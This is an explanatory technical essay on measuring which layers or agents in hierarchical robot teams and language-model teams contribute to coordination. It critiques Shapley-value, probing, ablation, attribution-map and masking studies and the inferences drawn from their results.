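An example from Mahjoub and colleagues shows a related problem. In a simulated battle with several kinds of unit, the best strategy requires some marines to die early. Under one learning algorithm, the marines divided into groups of higher and lower importance. Mahjoub and colleagues attribute this to the early deaths, since a dead marine cannot earn further reward. If a marine's early death allows the other units to win, the marine has contributed a great deal, but its average over the remaining steps will be low. Including such delayed effects requires running the altered team to the end of the episode.

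### Dividing a prediction instead of a result

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, show that Shapley values calculated from a value function do not explain how well an agent performs. A value function predicts the total future reward from a given situation, and many learning algorithms already produce one. One could calculate Shapley values by hiding some of its inputs and measuring how the prediction changes, which avoids the heavy computation of running whole episodes. However, the value function predicts the reward the original policy will receive when it acts with all of its information, so these values leave out any effect that losing an input would have on the agent's behaviour.

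They demonstrate the problem with a small grid in which the best move is always north. The agent needs neither of its coordinates to choose a move, but the value function gives the north–south coordinate a value of −0.5 in the starting row. The expected return is 8 from that row and 9 from the next. Without knowing the agent's row, one would predict the average, 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the starting row lowers the prediction by 0.5, to 8, but does not affect what the agent earns.

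Shapley values computed from an agent's value function can also give no credit to information the agent needs. An agent that plays noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its value function always predicts 0. Every square therefore has a Shapley value of zero, even when the agent needs to see the opponent's two marks to know which square to block. Beechey and colleagues instead hid squares from the agent and measured how well it then played, and this method gave the opponent's marks credit.

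Like the perfect player, the two robots always succeed, so an accurate value function predicts success whichever layer's output we hide from it. Both layers would receive zero credit, whereas each receives one half when we actually remove the layers. As a team performs better, its predicted return varies less, so this calculation can assign less credit.

In their 2025 paper, Beechey and colleagues distinguish between explaining behaviour, outcomes and predictions. In one of their examples, a vehicle turns right at a junction because of a sign, but a left turn would have led to the destination by an equally short route. The sign explains the vehicle's behaviour but contributes nothing to the outcome. Similarly, the high level of a team's policy might decide which robot takes which door when any robot may take either. Its choice explains where each robot goes but contributes nothing to the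 team's outcome, because the reverse choice would have done just as well.

### Coalitions inside a value function

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, build joint contributions directly into the value function of a flat team. A plain sum of one value per agent leaves no room for two agents achieving something together. Their method, QCoFr, includes products of the agents' values:

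Q_total = Σ c × Q₁^p₁ × Q₂^p₂ × … × Qₙ^pₙ,

with one coefficient c for each combination of powers. The coefficient of Q₁Q₂, for example, represents what agents 1 and 2 add as a pair. Since the number of possible groups grows exponentially, QCoFr does not learn a separate coefficient for each of them. It computes the total from nested fractions such as 1/(w₁·Q + 1/(w₂·Q)), where Q is the list of the agents' values and w₁ and w₂ are learned weights, and the coefficients follow from the weights. The depth of nesting limits how many agents' values can interact, and the cost grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

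A small example shows how this differs from a Shapley value. Suppose

Q_total = 2Q₁ + Q₂ + 3Q₁Q₂,

where an agent's value is 1 if it takes part and 0 if it doesn't. Agent 1 alone achieves 2, agent 2 alone achieves 1, and together they achieve 6. The Shapley values are 3.5 and 2.5, because the joint gain of 3 is split equally. The formula keeps the joint gain separate, so a reader can see that half of the result comes from cooperation.

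However, the coefficients describe a prediction, so the objection of Beechey and colleagues also applies to them. QCoFr also uses Q_total only during training. Afterwards, each agent picks the action with the highest value under its own Qᵢ, and the design guarantees that these separate choices also maximise Q_total. Deleting every joint term from the trained team would therefore not change its behaviour. The coefficients may show how the learning algorithm assigned credit during training, but they cannot show what the trained team depends on.

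### Four interventions on the same teams

*Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the choice of intervention matters in practice, using teams of language models. In one of its tasks, PlanCraft, a team has to make objects from raw materials under the rules of Minecraft. Five workers have different jobs and tools. For example, a Recipe Scout can only look up recipes, while a Crafter can also move and smelt materials. Some teams also have an orchestrator, which assigns subtasks, sends instructions between rounds and puts together the final answer, but cannot act in the game. The orchestrator is the closest equivalent of a high-level policy, though the agents did not learn to work together by reinforcement learning.

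Lu and colleagues intervened on every combination of agents in four ways. Ablation removed an agent. Introspective removal left the team unchanged and used another language model to estimate how the team would have done without the agent. Model replacement kept the agent's job and instructions but ran it on a different language model. Prompt optimisation gave the agent improved instructions. For each kind of intervention, they calculated the Shapley value of the change, so a negative value means that changing the agent harmed the team.

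To measure how unevenly a team's influence was distributed, they first turned the values into proportions, pᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σ|φⱼ|, and then calculated a normalised entropy,

H = −(1 / log n) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

H is 1 if all n agents have equally large values and 0 if one agent has all the influence. For the two robots' layers, H would be 1 for success and 0 for separation. The table gives the results for PlanCraft. Workers in an independent team do not communicate, and those in a decentralised team share their findings as equals. Workers in a centralised team communicate only through an orchestrator, and those in a hybrid team can also communicate directly.

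| Intervention | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.724 | 0.713 | 0.580 | 0.599 |
| Introspective removal | 0.860 | 0.808 | 0.422 | 0.424 |
| Model replacement | 0.711 | 0.469 | 0.929 | 0.817 |
| Prompt optimisation | 0.796 | 0.657 | 0.811 | 0.728 |

In the teams with an orchestrator, influence appears concentrated when agents are removed and widely spread when they are replaced or given better instructions. The orchestrator's own values explain much of this difference. Across the four tasks that Lu and colleagues used, removing the orchestrator did more harm than removing any other agent in every centralised and hybrid team, lowering success by 0.16 to 0.34 on average over the combinations. Running it on a different model changed success by between −0.04 and +0.03. These teams could hardly work without an orchestrator, but it made little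 difference which of the two models they used for it. The large effect of removal therefore does not show that the orchestrator's plans were especially good. Removing it from a centralised team also removes the only channel between the workers and the agent that puts together the answer.

The high entropies for model replacement need more caution. The formula uses absolute values, so it ignores whether a change helped or harmed, and it also ignores the overall size of the effects. Replacement effects were typically about half the size of ablation effects, and 46 per cent were positive. If all the true effects were zero and the estimates were independent noise with equal variance, a team of six would have an average entropy of about 0.86. The values of 0.929 and 0.817 could mean that influence was spread evenly, or that there was hardly any influence to measure.

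The results for leaving out one agent at a time give further reason for doubt. Lu and colleagues describe their pattern as broadly similar, but in the centralised PlanCraft team, this method gave an entropy of 0.387 for model replacement, compared with 0.929 for the Shapley values. The 0.387 was also lower than the 0.534 for ablation, which reverses the contrast between replacement and ablation. The finding about the orchestrator is better supported because it rests on effect sizes and recurs across tasks.

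Using a language model to predict the effect of removing agents used far fewer resources than actually removing them, but it was unreliable. On PlanCraft, its predictions were wrong for 30 to 52 per cent of individual tasks, mostly because it predicted success where the reduced team failed. The most advanced model tested was no better at this than a smaller one. In centralised teams, the predictions still ranked the combinations of agents moderately well, but their errors were larger than those from guessing the average every time. An engineer who uses a language model to identify from a robot team's logs which layer mattered should expect similar problems until someone has checked its answers against real interventions.

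Leaving out one agent at a time was a better way to save money. For ablation on PlanCraft, it cost about 57 dollars per team design, compared with 264 dollars for all combinations. Across the tasks and interventions, its rankings generally agreed fairly well with the Shapley value rankings, with average rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.82. Agreement was much weaker, between 0.10 and 0.50, in a set of office tasks where two agents had exactly the same job. Removing either one made little difference to the full team, but each was useful in smaller teams that lacked the other. Teammates that share a policy are often interchangeable in this way, so the cheaper method is riskier for robot teams than one would expect from the overall correlations.

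How the agents ranked also depended on the outcome measured. Lu and colleagues also examined a team of simulated doctors, judging it on diagnostic accuracy and on questions of medical ethics, and the agents' ranking on one score was nearly the reverse of their ranking on the other. Replacing the model behind the specialist lowered accuracy slightly but raised the ethics score by 0.06, more than any other replacement did.

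A useful experiment on a layered robot team would compare removing the high level with replacing it with one from a second training run, provided that both runs use commands with the same meaning, such as target positions. If coordination collapsed after the removal but recovered fully with the substitute, the team would need a high level of this kind but not the particular choices the original had learned. If coordination was also poor with the substitute, the two layers, or the robots, may have adapted to each other during training in ways that another high level cannot reproduce.

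## Tracing information about teammates through the layers

A robot can respond to a teammate only if information about the teammate reaches its actions. In a layered policy, the design often reveals which route that information must take, before anyone runs an experiment. The four-legged soccer robots are a clear case, because their skills receive nothing about teammates. Let x be everything the low level observes, h the high level's output, T the teammates' positions and movements, and a the action. Then

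p(a | x, h, T) = p(a | x, h).

Once we know x and h, also knowing T does not help us predict the action, so any direct response to a teammate must pass through h.

Indirect responses to teammates can bypass the command, because teammates (T) can affect what the low level observes (x). For example, a teammate can nudge the ball, which changes what the dribbling skill observes, or bump into the robot, which changes the readings from its body. Information can also outlast the command that carried it. A low level with memory can store earlier commands, and even without memory, the robot's position can reflect an earlier command, such as one that sent it to the left wing a second ago. Replacing the current command therefore doesn't erase everything the high level has passed on.

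We also can't tell from the route which layer makes the decision. The high level could just pass on a teammate's position, and the low level could then choose the response.

Finally, a team can coordinate without any information about teammates. In the door example, the high level's commands keep the two robots apart, but the robots never observe each other, so a search for such information would find none in either layer. Tracing this information shows how robots respond to one another but misses coordination that doesn't depend on those responses.

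### Humanoid footballers trained in three stages

In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind trained simulated humanoids to play two-against-two football. Each player has 56 joints and sets a new target position for each joint every 30 milliseconds.

The first training stage produced a low-level motor controller. Liu and colleagues cut about an hour and three quarters of motion-capture recordings of human footballers into 1,245 snippets, trained a separate policy to imitate each snippet, and compressed these policies into one network. The network, which stayed fixed after this stage, takes a list of 60 numbers, called the "motor intention", and readings from the player's own body, and outputs the joint targets.

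In the second stage, players trained alone on four drills: following a moving target, dribbling, shooting and kicking to a target. Liu and colleagues turned the best policy for each drill into a "drill prior", which imitates the drill's movements without being given the drill's target. In the third stage, a population of 16 players learned the full game over about six weeks, with each team made up of two copies of the same player. A penalty discouraged players from moving very differently from the drill priors.

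The finished player has two layers, a football policy that chooses a motor intention at every step and a fixed motor controller. Only the football policy observes the ball and the other players. The argument from architecture works well here because the controller also has no memory, so physical contact is the main way a teammate can affect it directly. The controller is also unlikely to make decisions about teammates, since it learned from each human's movements separately.

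To measure coordination, Liu and colleagues defined division of labour as

1 − (share of time with both teammates within 2 m of the ball) / (share of time with at least one within 2 m).

It fell during roughly the first day of training, when both teammates chased the ball, and later rose above 0.85. By the end of training, 6 per cent of touches were passes of at least 5 metres, and about 40 per cent of passes travelled more than 10 metres. Players also moved into better positions to receive a pass and score, according to a measure that analysts use for human football.

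The motor controller stayed the same throughout, like the ants' frozen walking controller, so the change from crowding to sharing the work must have come from the football policy. This is the study's best evidence about which layer learned to coordinate.

Liu and colleagues say that their rewards do not directly encourage coordination. However, as in the four-legged soccer team, one of them rewards a player for moving towards the ball only if that player is the closest on its team to the ball. This reward cannot be the whole explanation, because division of labour fell at first even with this reward.

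### Reading teammates from a layer's activity

To find out what a layer represents, researchers often fit a probe, a small model that predicts a fact from the layer's activity. They record the activity over many time steps and label each step with the fact, such as whether a teammate is closest to the ball. Then they fit the probe, a linear classifier, to part of the data and test it on the rest. To check whether the layer's activity predicts a teammate's future behaviour, they take the label from a later time step.

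Liu and colleagues fitted probes to the football policy's recurrent memory, using 500,000 time steps from 512 games. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of classifier to the player's raw observations from five successive steps. The table shows some of the results. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Fact about the current state | From raw observations | From the policy's memory |
|---|---|---|
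| Player itself is closest to the ball | 65% | 88% |
| Teammate is closest to the ball | 62% | 84% |
| Teammate is within 2 m of the ball | 69% | 87% |
| Teammate is in its own half | 57% | 73% |
| Teammate is on the ground | 87% | 79% |

Most facts were easier to read from the memory than from the observations. The exception was whether the teammate had fallen, which Liu and colleagues suggest may matter less to the player's behaviour. A nonlinear classifier scored 85 per cent on whether the teammate was closest to the ball, hardly better than the linear one.

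Probes can also compare layers. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) did this for a flat team of three agents that each move to a landmark. It tried to predict the other agents' final landmarks from an agent's observations, its two hidden layers and its actions. The first hidden layer gave the best results, with an accuracy of 50 to 70 per cent, while the actions gave no information. The agents may still have responded to one another. A probe that sees only a step to the left may fail even if the agent chose it in response to a teammate, because the same step can lead to different landmarks depending on where the agent stands.

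The opposite error is more common. A probe can succeed even though the policy never uses the information. Suppose one unit in a robot's high level copies a teammate's position, but its weights to all later units are zero. A probe would read the position perfectly, but changing that unit would not affect the action.

A probe may also pick up something merely correlated with the teammate. For example, a player that tracks only its own distance from the ball can often tell that a teammate is closest, because when it is far away, someone else must be. A linear classifier cannot easily use raw coordinates to compare distances, but even a network with random weights might make this comparison easier. An untrained network would therefore be a useful second baseline.

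Liu and colleagues also found that better players' memories allowed more accurate predictions of future events in the game. This held among five players from one population and among players from four training schemes. Better players might play well because they anticipate events, but their games could also be easier to predict, for example because skilled players fall over less. The accuracies were averages over many facts, so they do not measure predictions about teammates separately.

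Newer work has the same problem. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) found that robot policies succeeded more often on instructions whose target was easier to decode from the policies' activity, but it warns that the association "does not establish causality". *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) probes driving policies for predictions about surrounding vehicles and for the car's own plan. Comparing the two is more informative than looking at either alone, but a shared cause, such as a confusing junction, could make both wrong at once.

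Testing whether a policy uses the information a probe decodes requires changing that information inside the network. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that researchers have used the directions probes find in a network's activity to steer the network as well as to read it. In the football policy, one could shift the memory along the direction for "teammate is closest to the ball" and see whether the player stops chasing it. A shift of equal size in a random direction would serve as a control.

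In *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues make such interventions easier by training agents whose actions depend on concepts that people can understand. By intervening on these concepts, they could reliably detect whether agents had learned to coordinate, even in environments that did not require it. They also found evidence that the method can detect lazy agents. Their agents performed as well as standard ones, but an engineer with a standard team would have to train a new one to use this method.

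### Moving one teammate at a time

Another way to test whether a policy uses information about a teammate is to alter the observation itself. Liu and colleagues used a measure called counterfactual policy divergence. They took the starting state of a game, recorded the probabilities that the policy assigned to its possible actions, moved a single object to a random place on the pitch, and recorded the probabilities again. The KL divergence between the two distributions, averaged over many states and placements, is the measure for that object:

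CPD(b) = average of D_KL(π(· | b moved) ‖ π(· | b in place)).

After about five hours of training, moving the ball changed a player's choices 40 times as much as moving its teammate did, and 700 times as much as moving an opponent did. By the end of training, the football policy had become much more sensitive to other players, and the ball's effect was less than 5 times the teammate's and about 10 times an opponent's. Unlike a probe, this measure shows that the policy's choices depend on the teammate's position, because nothing else in the state changed when the teammate was moved.

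The ratios exaggerate the differences somewhat. For two bell curves of the same width σ with centres d apart, the KL divergence is d²/2σ², so it grows with the square of the distance. If the policy's distributions kept the same width, a ratio of 40 would mean that moving the ball shifted the preferred action about 6 times as far as moving the teammate, and a ratio of 5 about twice as far.

A large divergence may not mean teamwork, since a player that only avoids bumping into people would also react to its teammate's position. The test also covers only the first step of a game, with the player's memory in a random state, so it misses any response that depends on what the teammate did earlier.

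A second experiment tested something closer to teamwork. Liu and colleagues placed one attacker deep in its own half with the ball, put its teammate on the left or right wing at random, and recorded whether the attacker kicked the ball forward towards the teammate's side. Kicking without regard to the teammate would score 50 per cent. Early in training the score fell below this, but it reached 60 per cent by the end. Episodes in which a defender touched the ball first, or the attacker kicked it backwards, counted as half a success, which pulls the score towards 50. For instance, if this happened in half of the episodes, the attacker would have chosen the correct side in 70 per cent of the others. Because the teammate's side was random, the experiment links the teammate's position to what the player did with the ball, though the effect is modest.

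We know from the football team's architecture that these responses pass through the high level. In Guo and colleagues' subgoal system and the carrying robot, both layers receive information about others, so an experimenter would have to alter each layer's observations separately to trace the responses.

Suppose robot A in the two-door example could see robot B. When B is on A's right, A's high level steers A 0.1 units to the left and its low level adds another 0.03. When B is on A's left, both layers steer the other way. The table shows how A's sideways step changes when B is on the right but we change the input to one or both layers to show B on the left.

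| Layers that observe B on the left | Sideways step (left is positive) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.13 | 0 |
| High level only | −0.07 | 0.20 |
| Low level only | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Both | −0.13 | 0.26 |

The high level accounts for 0.20 of the 0.26 units, or 77 per cent of the response. The two layers' effects sum exactly to the total response because their outputs are added together. The effects might not sum this way if the policy used a gate or a safety projection. Conflicting observations could also cause a distribution shift.

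This is a simple form of activation patching, in which an experimenter runs a network on two inputs and inserts part of its activity from one run into the other. It resembles swapping outputs between episodes, except that here the two inputs differ only in the teammate. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for using such methods on trained teams. The applications to multi-agent policies they describe mostly use other methods: Shapley values, measures of how much agents' policies differ, extraction of simpler policies, and policies that predict concepts. They discuss activation patching mainly as an opportunity, along with the search for circuits (small groups of connected parts that carry out a computation) and sparse autoencoders (networks that break activity down into simpler features).

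### Training the footballers differently

Liu and colleagues also retrained the players under three other schemes, with three populations for each. All the populations used the same motor controller.

Without the drill priors, all three populations learned poor ways of moving. Players in two rolled across the pitch, and those in the third could run but fell on the ball and hit it with their hands. With the drill priors but only the rewards for scoring and conceding goals, players did score but could not get up after a fall. Both schemes produced much weaker teams, but we can't learn much about coordination from this, as with the ants that never learned to walk.

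In the remaining scheme, players earned extra rewards for kicking towards a teammate and for spreading out. They played somewhat worse than the standard players, and the ball's average speed towards the opponents' goal was about 30 per cent lower. Most other measures of behaviour hardly changed. Players in this game therefore did not need explicit rewards for coordination to coordinate well.

The drill priors also make attribution difficult because they are not part of the finished player, so they cannot be switched off. Liu and colleagues compared the player's choices with those of the drill policies while it played. Most of the time, the player was closest to the policy for following a target. As it prepared to kick, it became less similar to that policy and more similar to the ones for shooting, dribbling and kicking to a target. This suggests that the player kept some of what it had learned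 from the drills.

These experiments show that coordination is learned in the football policy, but not which part of the policy is responsible. The policy has a separate encoder for teammates, an attention module that combines information about pairs of players, and a recurrent memory. Liu and colleagues do not report removing any of these or feeding the trained player false observations of its teammate throughout a game. Such false observations could show how much of the division of labour depends on seeing the teammate and how much on simple habits, such as running upfield whenever the ball is far away.

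### Mapping what matters in a camera image

When robots observe their surroundings through a camera, there is no separate number for a teammate's position that an experimenter could change. An attribution map instead gives every pixel a score for its effect on the action. One common method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image x′, such as a black one, and gradually turns it into the real image x. Along the way, it adds up how sensitive the output F is to each pixel:

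score of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs for the two images. They depend on the baseline, just as the effect of removing a component depends on the value that replaces it. If the baseline is black, the black parts of a teammate's arm always score zero, because xᵢ equals x′ᵢ there.

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Collaborative Dynamics into Latent Space for Implicit Coordination*, used such maps to study teams of two to four simulated robot arms. Each arm has its own policy and camera and cannot communicate with the others. A module in each arm produces a latent, a list of 256 numbers meant to summarise what the whole team is about to do. During training, one network computes the latent from the future joint positions of all the arms, while another learns to infer it from a single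 arm's camera image and the task instruction. Only the second network is used after training. Each arm's policy chooses movements using the latent and the arm's own camera images and joint positions.

Teams with the latent succeeded in 38 per cent of episodes on average across six tasks, while teams trained without it succeeded in 9 per cent. Park and colleagues published attribution maps for one task, Take Photo, in which four arms position an object and a camera and press the shutter. With the latent, an arm's movements depended on the image regions showing its own and its teammates' joints and grippers. Without it, the map was sparse and centred on the arm itself. Park and colleagues conclude that the latent captures how the arms coordinate.

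The maps fit this explanation but give it limited support. In Take Photo, success was only 8 per cent with the latent and 3 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance over 100 episodes each. The maps also compare a successful episode with a failed one, so the two arms faced different scenes part of the time. A fairer comparison would give both policies the same images.

The gap in success across all six tasks is much more convincing, but information about teammates may not be its only cause. The arm policy gets the task instruction and features from a large pre-trained image network only through the latent, so removing the latent removes these too. Park and colleagues point out that the arm without the latent failed to grab an object, which requires no coordination, and suggest that the latent also helps an arm follow its own progress. A good control would train the same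 networks to learn a latent from only the arm's own future movements. If teams with this control did nearly as well as the full system, most of the benefit would not come from information about teammates.

Poupart and colleagues warn more generally about the known shortcomings of such maps and recommend testing explanations on unfamiliar inputs. For the robot arms, one could cover the teammates in the camera image and check whether the arm's movements change as much as the map suggests.

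### Inferring team and agent behaviour from recordings

*Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for analysing a team from recordings alone, without access to its networks. The method describes each recorded episode with one latent variable for the team's joint behaviour and one for each agent's own behaviour. One network infers these variables from the episode, and a second is trained to reproduce each agent's actions from the current state and that agent's variable. A training penalty links the two levels by keeping the agents' variables close to what the joint variable predicts. Episodes with similar variables form clusters that people can inspect.

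In one test, two agents could each go to region A or region B, and they earned a reward unless both chose B. Omidshafiei and colleagues recorded 50 training runs. Each agent had learned to go to A in some runs and to B in others, but of the four possible combinations, the method correctly found only the three rewarded ones as main clusters. In one run, the team kept switching between two joint behaviours. The agents' variables showed that one agent behaved consistently while the other kept changing its preference, so the method could identify which agent was responsible for the switching.

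It also worked on more complicated movement. In a simulated running animal, one agent controlled the back leg and another the front leg. Two styles of running had similar variables for the back leg but different ones for the front leg, and images of the movement confirmed this. For recordings of OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents from four stages of training, the clusters closely matched labels people gave these stages, such as "fort building". Without separate variables for each agent, the error in predicting actions rose from 1.3 to 6.9 in a hill-climbing task and from 2.4 to 5.0 in the task with regions A and B.

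These two levels are parts of the model that describes the recordings, not layers of the agents' policies. The agents in the task with two regions learned separately, and neither had a component that planned for both. A joint variable can summarise a team's behaviour well even if no part of the team computes anything like it. If the two robots at the doors sometimes swapped sides, the method should find two joint behaviours, whichever layer caused the swap.

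One could compare the inferred variables with the recorded commands of a hierarchical team. If episodes with similar commands fell into the same clusters, the high level would be a plausible source of the differences in behaviour. If behaviour varied widely under the same commands, the low level or the environment would be a more likely source.

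## Inferring a layer's function from its contribution

In the two-door example, the high level produces all 4 units of separation between the robots, but this does not show that it plans their routes. Neither layer plans anything, and the high level always sends the same two sideways commands, +0.1 and −0.1. If we moved the doors from 2 to 6 units on either side of the middle, a layer that planned routes would send ±0.3. The high level would still send ±0.1, and each robot would finish 4 units short of its door.

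A component's contribution is the amount of some outcome that depends on it. Its functional role is what it does for the team, such as assigning targets or keeping a robot upright. A claim about a role covers how the component will respond in many situations, including untested ones, so one measured contribution usually fits several roles. Engineers can pick the wrong role by trusting a component's name, reading too much into the size of an effect, or mistaking a correlation for a cause.

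### From a name or position to a role

Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, note that researchers have no agreed definition of modularity, and they list limited interaction between modules and functional specialisation as separate properties. Structural modularity is the degree to which a network's connections divide it into distinct parts, and functional modularity is the degree to which those parts do different jobs. A hierarchical policy is usually structurally modular by design, since its layers are separate networks that exchange only commands. People who call one layer "the planner" assume that the policy is functionally modular as well.

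Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested this assumption on very small networks. Two modules of 25 artificial neurons each received an image of one handwritten digit. Each module had to recognise its own digit, but the task also depended on whether the two digits were both odd, both even or one of each. The modules therefore needed to share only about one bit of information. Béna and Goodman varied p, the fraction of the 625 possible connections between the modules that were active. With dense connections inside each module, the usual measure of structural modularity is

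Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p),

which is 0 when every possible connection is active and 0.5 when none is.

They measured specialisation in three ways after freezing the trained network:

- Probing: they trained a new network to read the digits from each module's activity. A specialised module should reveal its own digit much better than the other one.
- Ablation: they trained a new network to read the digits from both modules together, then masked one module and measured the loss of accuracy.
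- Correlation: they held one digit fixed, varied the other and compared the module's activity each time. Activity that hardly changes suggests that the module deals mainly with the fixed digit.

By all three measures, specialisation was weak even when Q exceeded 0.4, which researchers consider very modular, and rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. At Q = 0.4, about 69 of the 625 connections are active, which is evidently more than enough for the modules to share work. A 2021 preprint with the same title had concluded that structural modularity guarantees specialisation only at extreme levels.

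The three measures agree, which is reassuring, but they all concern the information in a module's activity. Even the ablation tests a newly trained reader rather than the original network's performance on its task. The measures could therefore agree about information that the network never uses.

When both modules received both digits, they specialised mainly if each was too small to recognise two digits by itself. Specialisation also changed as information passed between the modules, so a module's role may differ a few steps later. These results show that separate modules don't always specialise. But the networks only classified images, so the results can't be used to estimate how often the layers of a robot team fail to specialise.

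In teams of language models, a role may be only a paragraph of instructions. Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, gave such teams competition mathematics problems. One language model filled the roles of Planner, Executor and Reviewer, which took turns for up to six cycles. Yang and colleagues also deleted the role instructions while keeping the order of turns and the number of calls, and repeated the experiment with three different models. All three agents gave their own final answer in at most 12.0 per cent of first cycles with roles and at least 84.6 per cent without them, so the instructions created a division of labour.

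That division did not improve the first answer the team submitted. With the model gemma-4, accuracy was the same with and without roles, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference was about 1.6 percentage points either side of zero. With gpt-oss, accuracy was 5 points higher without roles. A component can therefore have the role its name suggests and still contribute nothing to a particular outcome.

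An engineer can check a description of a component's function by predicting behaviour that only a component with that function would show, and then testing for it. For example, if a robot team's high level assigns targets, blocking one robot's path should cause the high level to give that robot's target to a teammate. If it keeps sending the same commands, "assigns targets" is the wrong description, even if those commands contribute a lot to the team's behaviour.

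### From a large contribution to a specific function

In another comparison by Yang and colleagues, roles appeared to help a team correct its mistakes. After each answer, an evaluator that knew the solution told the team whether it was right and, if it was wrong, gave a hint. With gemma-4, the team with roles eventually corrected 22.2 per cent of its wrong first answers, compared with 5.1 per cent for a team without roles. This difference alone does not establish that the division of labour helps agents find errors.

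However, the team without roles had also lost the evaluator's feedback, which normally arrived through a slot in the role instructions. When Yang and colleagues restored the feedback but not the roles, the team corrected 60.9 per cent of its wrong first answers. The original gap was due to the missing feedback, and when both teams had feedback, roles were a disadvantage.

If a robot team's low level learns about teammates only through the high level, removing the high level also removes that information. Worse coordination can then result from the missing information rather than from the loss of the high level's decisions. The remedy is to list everything that passes through the removed component and restore each item separately. If the low level coordinates just as well when it receives teammates' positions directly, the high level may have been relaying those positions rather than deciding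 how to respond to them. A low level that has never had such an input would need some retraining first.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, link parts of a network to functions, one function at a time. They freeze a trained network, choose a subtask and train a mask that keeps or deletes each weight. A penalty favours deleting weights, so the mask should keep only those that the subtask needs. They then invert the mask, which deletes these weights and keeps all the others. If the network now fails at the subtask but still performs other tasks, only that subtask needed the deleted weights.

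In one experiment, networks had to calculate two sums, a + b and c + d, modulo 100, each with its own inputs and outputs. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs for a feedforward network and for a recurrent one that received the inputs for both sums together. Guessing would give an accuracy of 1 per cent.

| Weights kept | Feedforward: first sum | Feedforward: second sum | Recurrent: first sum | Recurrent: second sum |
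|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those selected for the first sum | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| All the others | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |

The networks had learned addition twice, in largely separate weights, so the question of which part does the addition has two answers. Csordás and colleagues found that whether two operations shared weights depended more on where their inputs and outputs were than on how similar the operations were. A robot team's policy could likewise contain separate solutions to the same problem, such as one for giving way on the left and another for giving way on the right. An experiment that tests only one side would miss the other solution.

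One could train one mask on a layered team to keep the robots apart, with no reward for reaching the doors, and another to make a robot walk to a given door. If the weights for the first subtask lay almost entirely in the high level, that would be more specific evidence of the high level's function than a drop in overall success. But because there are so many weights to select from, mask training might produce a solution that the intact team never uses. Training masks on a team with random weights would show how easily this happens.

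### From a small effect to irrelevance

Removing a component can fail to reveal its role if the component is redundant, meaning that another can do the same job. The two additions are the same operation, but they are not redundant because neither set of weights can calculate the other's sum.

*Hierarchical and Partially Observable Goal-driven Policy Learning with Goals Relational Graph* (Ye and Yang, 2021) studies a single agent that searches a grid for a goal that is usually out of view. A high-level network picks one of the visible landmarks as a subgoal, and a low-level network moves the agent there. The agent also builds a graph that records how likely walking to one landmark is to bring another into view, and how soon. A search over this graph scores each visible landmark by how promising a route it offers to the final goal, and the high-level network receives these scores. The table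 shows success rates on maps the agent had not seen in training. The last column comes from a separate sample of goals, so it isn't an average of the other two.

| System | Familiar goals | New goals | All goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 57% | 70% | 74% |
| Without the high-level network | 56% | 65% | 66% |
| Without the graph's scores | 26% | 35% | 40% |

Removing the high-level network lowered performance by between 1 and 8 percentage points. The graph still proposed subgoals without the network, so the agent still had a good way of choosing them. The second row alone therefore does not show that the agent hardly needs to choose its subgoals well.

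Ye and Yang infer that the high-level network captures as much information as the graph. The last row makes this doubtful. The graph could largely replace the network, but the agent did far worse when the network had to choose without the graph's scores. This may be partly because the network receives information about the final goal through the scores, so without them it may lack the information to head for the right goal. Ye and Yang ran this ablation only in the grid world, and they caution that the high-level network might matter more in complex, realistic environments.

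To detect redundancy, one has to remove components together as well as separately. If E is the loss caused by a removal, then

R = E(both) − E(first) − E(second)

is positive when the two components can stand in for each other and negative when the team needs both. Suppose the low level of the two robots received the robot label and supplied any sideways motion missing from the high level's commands. Removing either the commands or this correction would leave the robots 4 units apart, while removing both would leave them at the same spot, so R = 4 − 0 − 0 = 4.

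A positive R doesn't show which component normally does the job. In this example, the low level's correction is zero at every step of an ordinary episode, so it is only a backup. An engineer could see this in a log of the layers' outputs. In other teams, both components may be active all the time and do overlapping work. In both cases, an engineer could simplify the team by removing either component, but would need to tell the cases apart to explain the team's present behaviour.

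Small effects are also hard to interpret when researchers measure them on single actions. In *At Equal Inference Cost*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) studied a team of language-model agents on 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation. An executor chose every action, a planner suggested a subgoal at regular intervals, and a critic wrote a one-line correction when the executor got stuck. All three used the same small model. Dylan and colleagues replayed the episodes with and without each agent's text and counted how often the executor's choice changed. The planner's text changed it in 75 of 537 cases (14 per cent), and the critic's in 66 of 163 (41 per cent).

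The team succeeded in 76.9 per cent of tasks, compared with 75.4 per cent for a single agent with automatically improved instructions, a difference of two tasks. The team also made 1.8 times as many calls to the model. Dylan and colleagues reasonably conclude that the additional agents did not justify the extra calls in this setting. They also call these agents "decorative", which is harder to reconcile with a critic that changed two in every five actions. They cite the critic's "restate rate" of zero as further evidence, but they define this rate as the share of the critic's notes that merely restate something, so a value of zero suggests, if anything, that the notes had new content.

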